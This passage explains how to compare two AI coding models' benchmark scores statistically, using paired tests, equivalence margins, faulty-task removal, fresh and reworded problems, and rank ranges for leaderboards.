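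| Tasks | Both solve | Only A | Only B | Neither | A | B | A's lead, 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 455 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 95.0% | 94.0% | −0.9 to 2.9 |
| 60 long tasks | 34 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 83.3% | 63.3% | 8.5 to 31.5 |
| 460 sound tasks | 436 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 96.5% | 97.2% | −2.2 to 0.9 |
| 42 long, sound tasks | 31 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 85.7% | 81.0% | −6.2 to 15.8 |
| 300 fresh, long tasks | 141 | 24 | 36 | 99 | 55.0% | 59.0% | −8.2 to 0.2 |
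| 460 sound tasks, altered | 421 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 93.9% | 95.9% | −3.9 to 0.0 |

The 95% Wilson interval is 92.7% to 96.6% for A's score and 91.6% to 95.8% for B's. If we treat the scores as independent, A leads by one percentage point, with a standard error of 1.4 points. So far, these results support only the claim that no difference was detected.

In the paired comparison, the models' results differ on 35 tasks, and A wins 20 to 15. Chance alone would often produce a split that uneven, so the evaluator still can't say that A is better. But pairing reduces the standard error to 1.2 points, which puts the whole 90% interval just inside the three-point margin. The evaluator can therefore say that the models are equal to within three points on tasks like these.

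That claim is weaker than it sounds, because both scores are close to 100%. If B's true success rate were 94% and A's were 96.9%, the gap would be within the margin, but A's odds of success would be twice B's. Harder tasks would show such a difference more clearly.

Sixty of the tasks would take a person more than an hour, and the evaluator had planned to analyse these separately. Only one of the two models solved 20 of them, and in 16 cases it was A. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.2% of the time, so the result passes even a stricter threshold that allows for analysing the long and short tasks separately. The evaluator can claim that A is better on this benchmark's long tasks if the benchmark's tests are sound.

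**Faulty tasks removed.** Reviewers who haven't seen the models' results check all 500 tasks and find faults in 40, including 18 of the long ones. A alone solved 11 of those 18, and B alone solved one. A may have memorized details that the tests require, or it may be good at guessing a project's conventions. Either way, most of its advantage on long tasks came from those with unfair or unreliable tests. On the 42 sound long tasks, A alone solved five and B alone solved three, which is too small a difference to show that A is better. The models can't be called equal on long tasks either, because with so few tasks A could still be 16 points ahead. On all 460 sound tasks, B is now slightly ahead, and the models are still equal to within three points.

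**Fresh problems.** The evaluator next collects 300 long tasks created after both models' training data. Both models fail many of them, so easy tasks can't mask a large difference. B solves 12 more than A, but if a fair coin decided each of the 60 tasks that only one model solved, the split would be at least this uneven about 15% of the time. The evaluator can again report only "no difference detected", and can't claim the models are equal within three points because the interval includes an 8-point lead for B. If B's true lead is four points, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 970 tasks.

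**Altered problems.** Finally, the evaluator rewords the issue reports and renames the code in the 460 sound tasks. A solves 12 fewer than before and B solves six fewer. The six-task difference between these drops has a standard error of about seven, so it is weak evidence that A relies more on familiar names. B's lead on the altered tasks isn't significant either, and the confidence interval is too wide to conclude that the models are equal.

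The evaluator can now say that the models are equal within three points on the benchmark's sound tasks in their original form, and that the longer and altered tasks show no reliable difference. B came out ahead in three of the last four rows, which may be a reason to run a larger test. But the altered tasks are versions of the same sound ones, so those three results are not independent evidence. If B is slightly better, readers who relied on the original headline, that A beats B by 95% to 94%, would have chosen the wrong model.

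### When is a tie more accurate than an order?

A ranking of two models is most likely to be wrong when the true gap between them is small compared with the standard error of the difference. If that standard error is 1.2 points, as in the paired comparison above, a model that is truly half a point better will score lower than its rival about 34% of the time. With a true lead of one point, this happens about 20% of the time, and with three points, less than 1%.

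A leaderboard can give tied models the same rank to avoid printing an order the scores don't support. But a model can be tied with two others that aren't tied with each other. Suppose two more models take the same 500-task benchmark and score 91.6% and 86.0%, and every difference has a standard error of about 1.2 points. After correcting for the six pairwise tests, two models count as tied unless their scores differ by more than about 3.2 points.

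| Model | Score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | 1–2 |
| B | 94.0% | 1–3 |
| C | 91.6% | 2–3 |
| D | 86.0% | 4 |

Models A and B may be too close to separate, as may B and C, even when A is clearly ahead of C. Putting all three in one group would hide the difference between A and C, while ranking them first, second and third would imply differences that the scores don't support. Giving each model a range of ranks avoids both problems. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly behind it.

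Zhang and colleagues used a similar idea to compare rankings of the 61 models on two benchmarks. They reordered models within the limits of their confidence intervals to make the two rankings agree as much as possible, so any remaining disagreement was statistically significant. Without this step, a chart of the two rankings would show many crossings that don't reflect significant differences.

Rank ranges cover only the uncertainty included in the standard error. They wouldn't make the September DeepSWE figures comparable, because the standard error doesn't account for the differences between the companies' set-ups. Ranking the four models would require running them all under the same conditions.

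If A and B cost the same and work equally fast, a user who must pick one does slightly better by choosing the higher score than by tossing a coin. But a one-point lead is weak evidence, and a difference in price can easily outweigh it.
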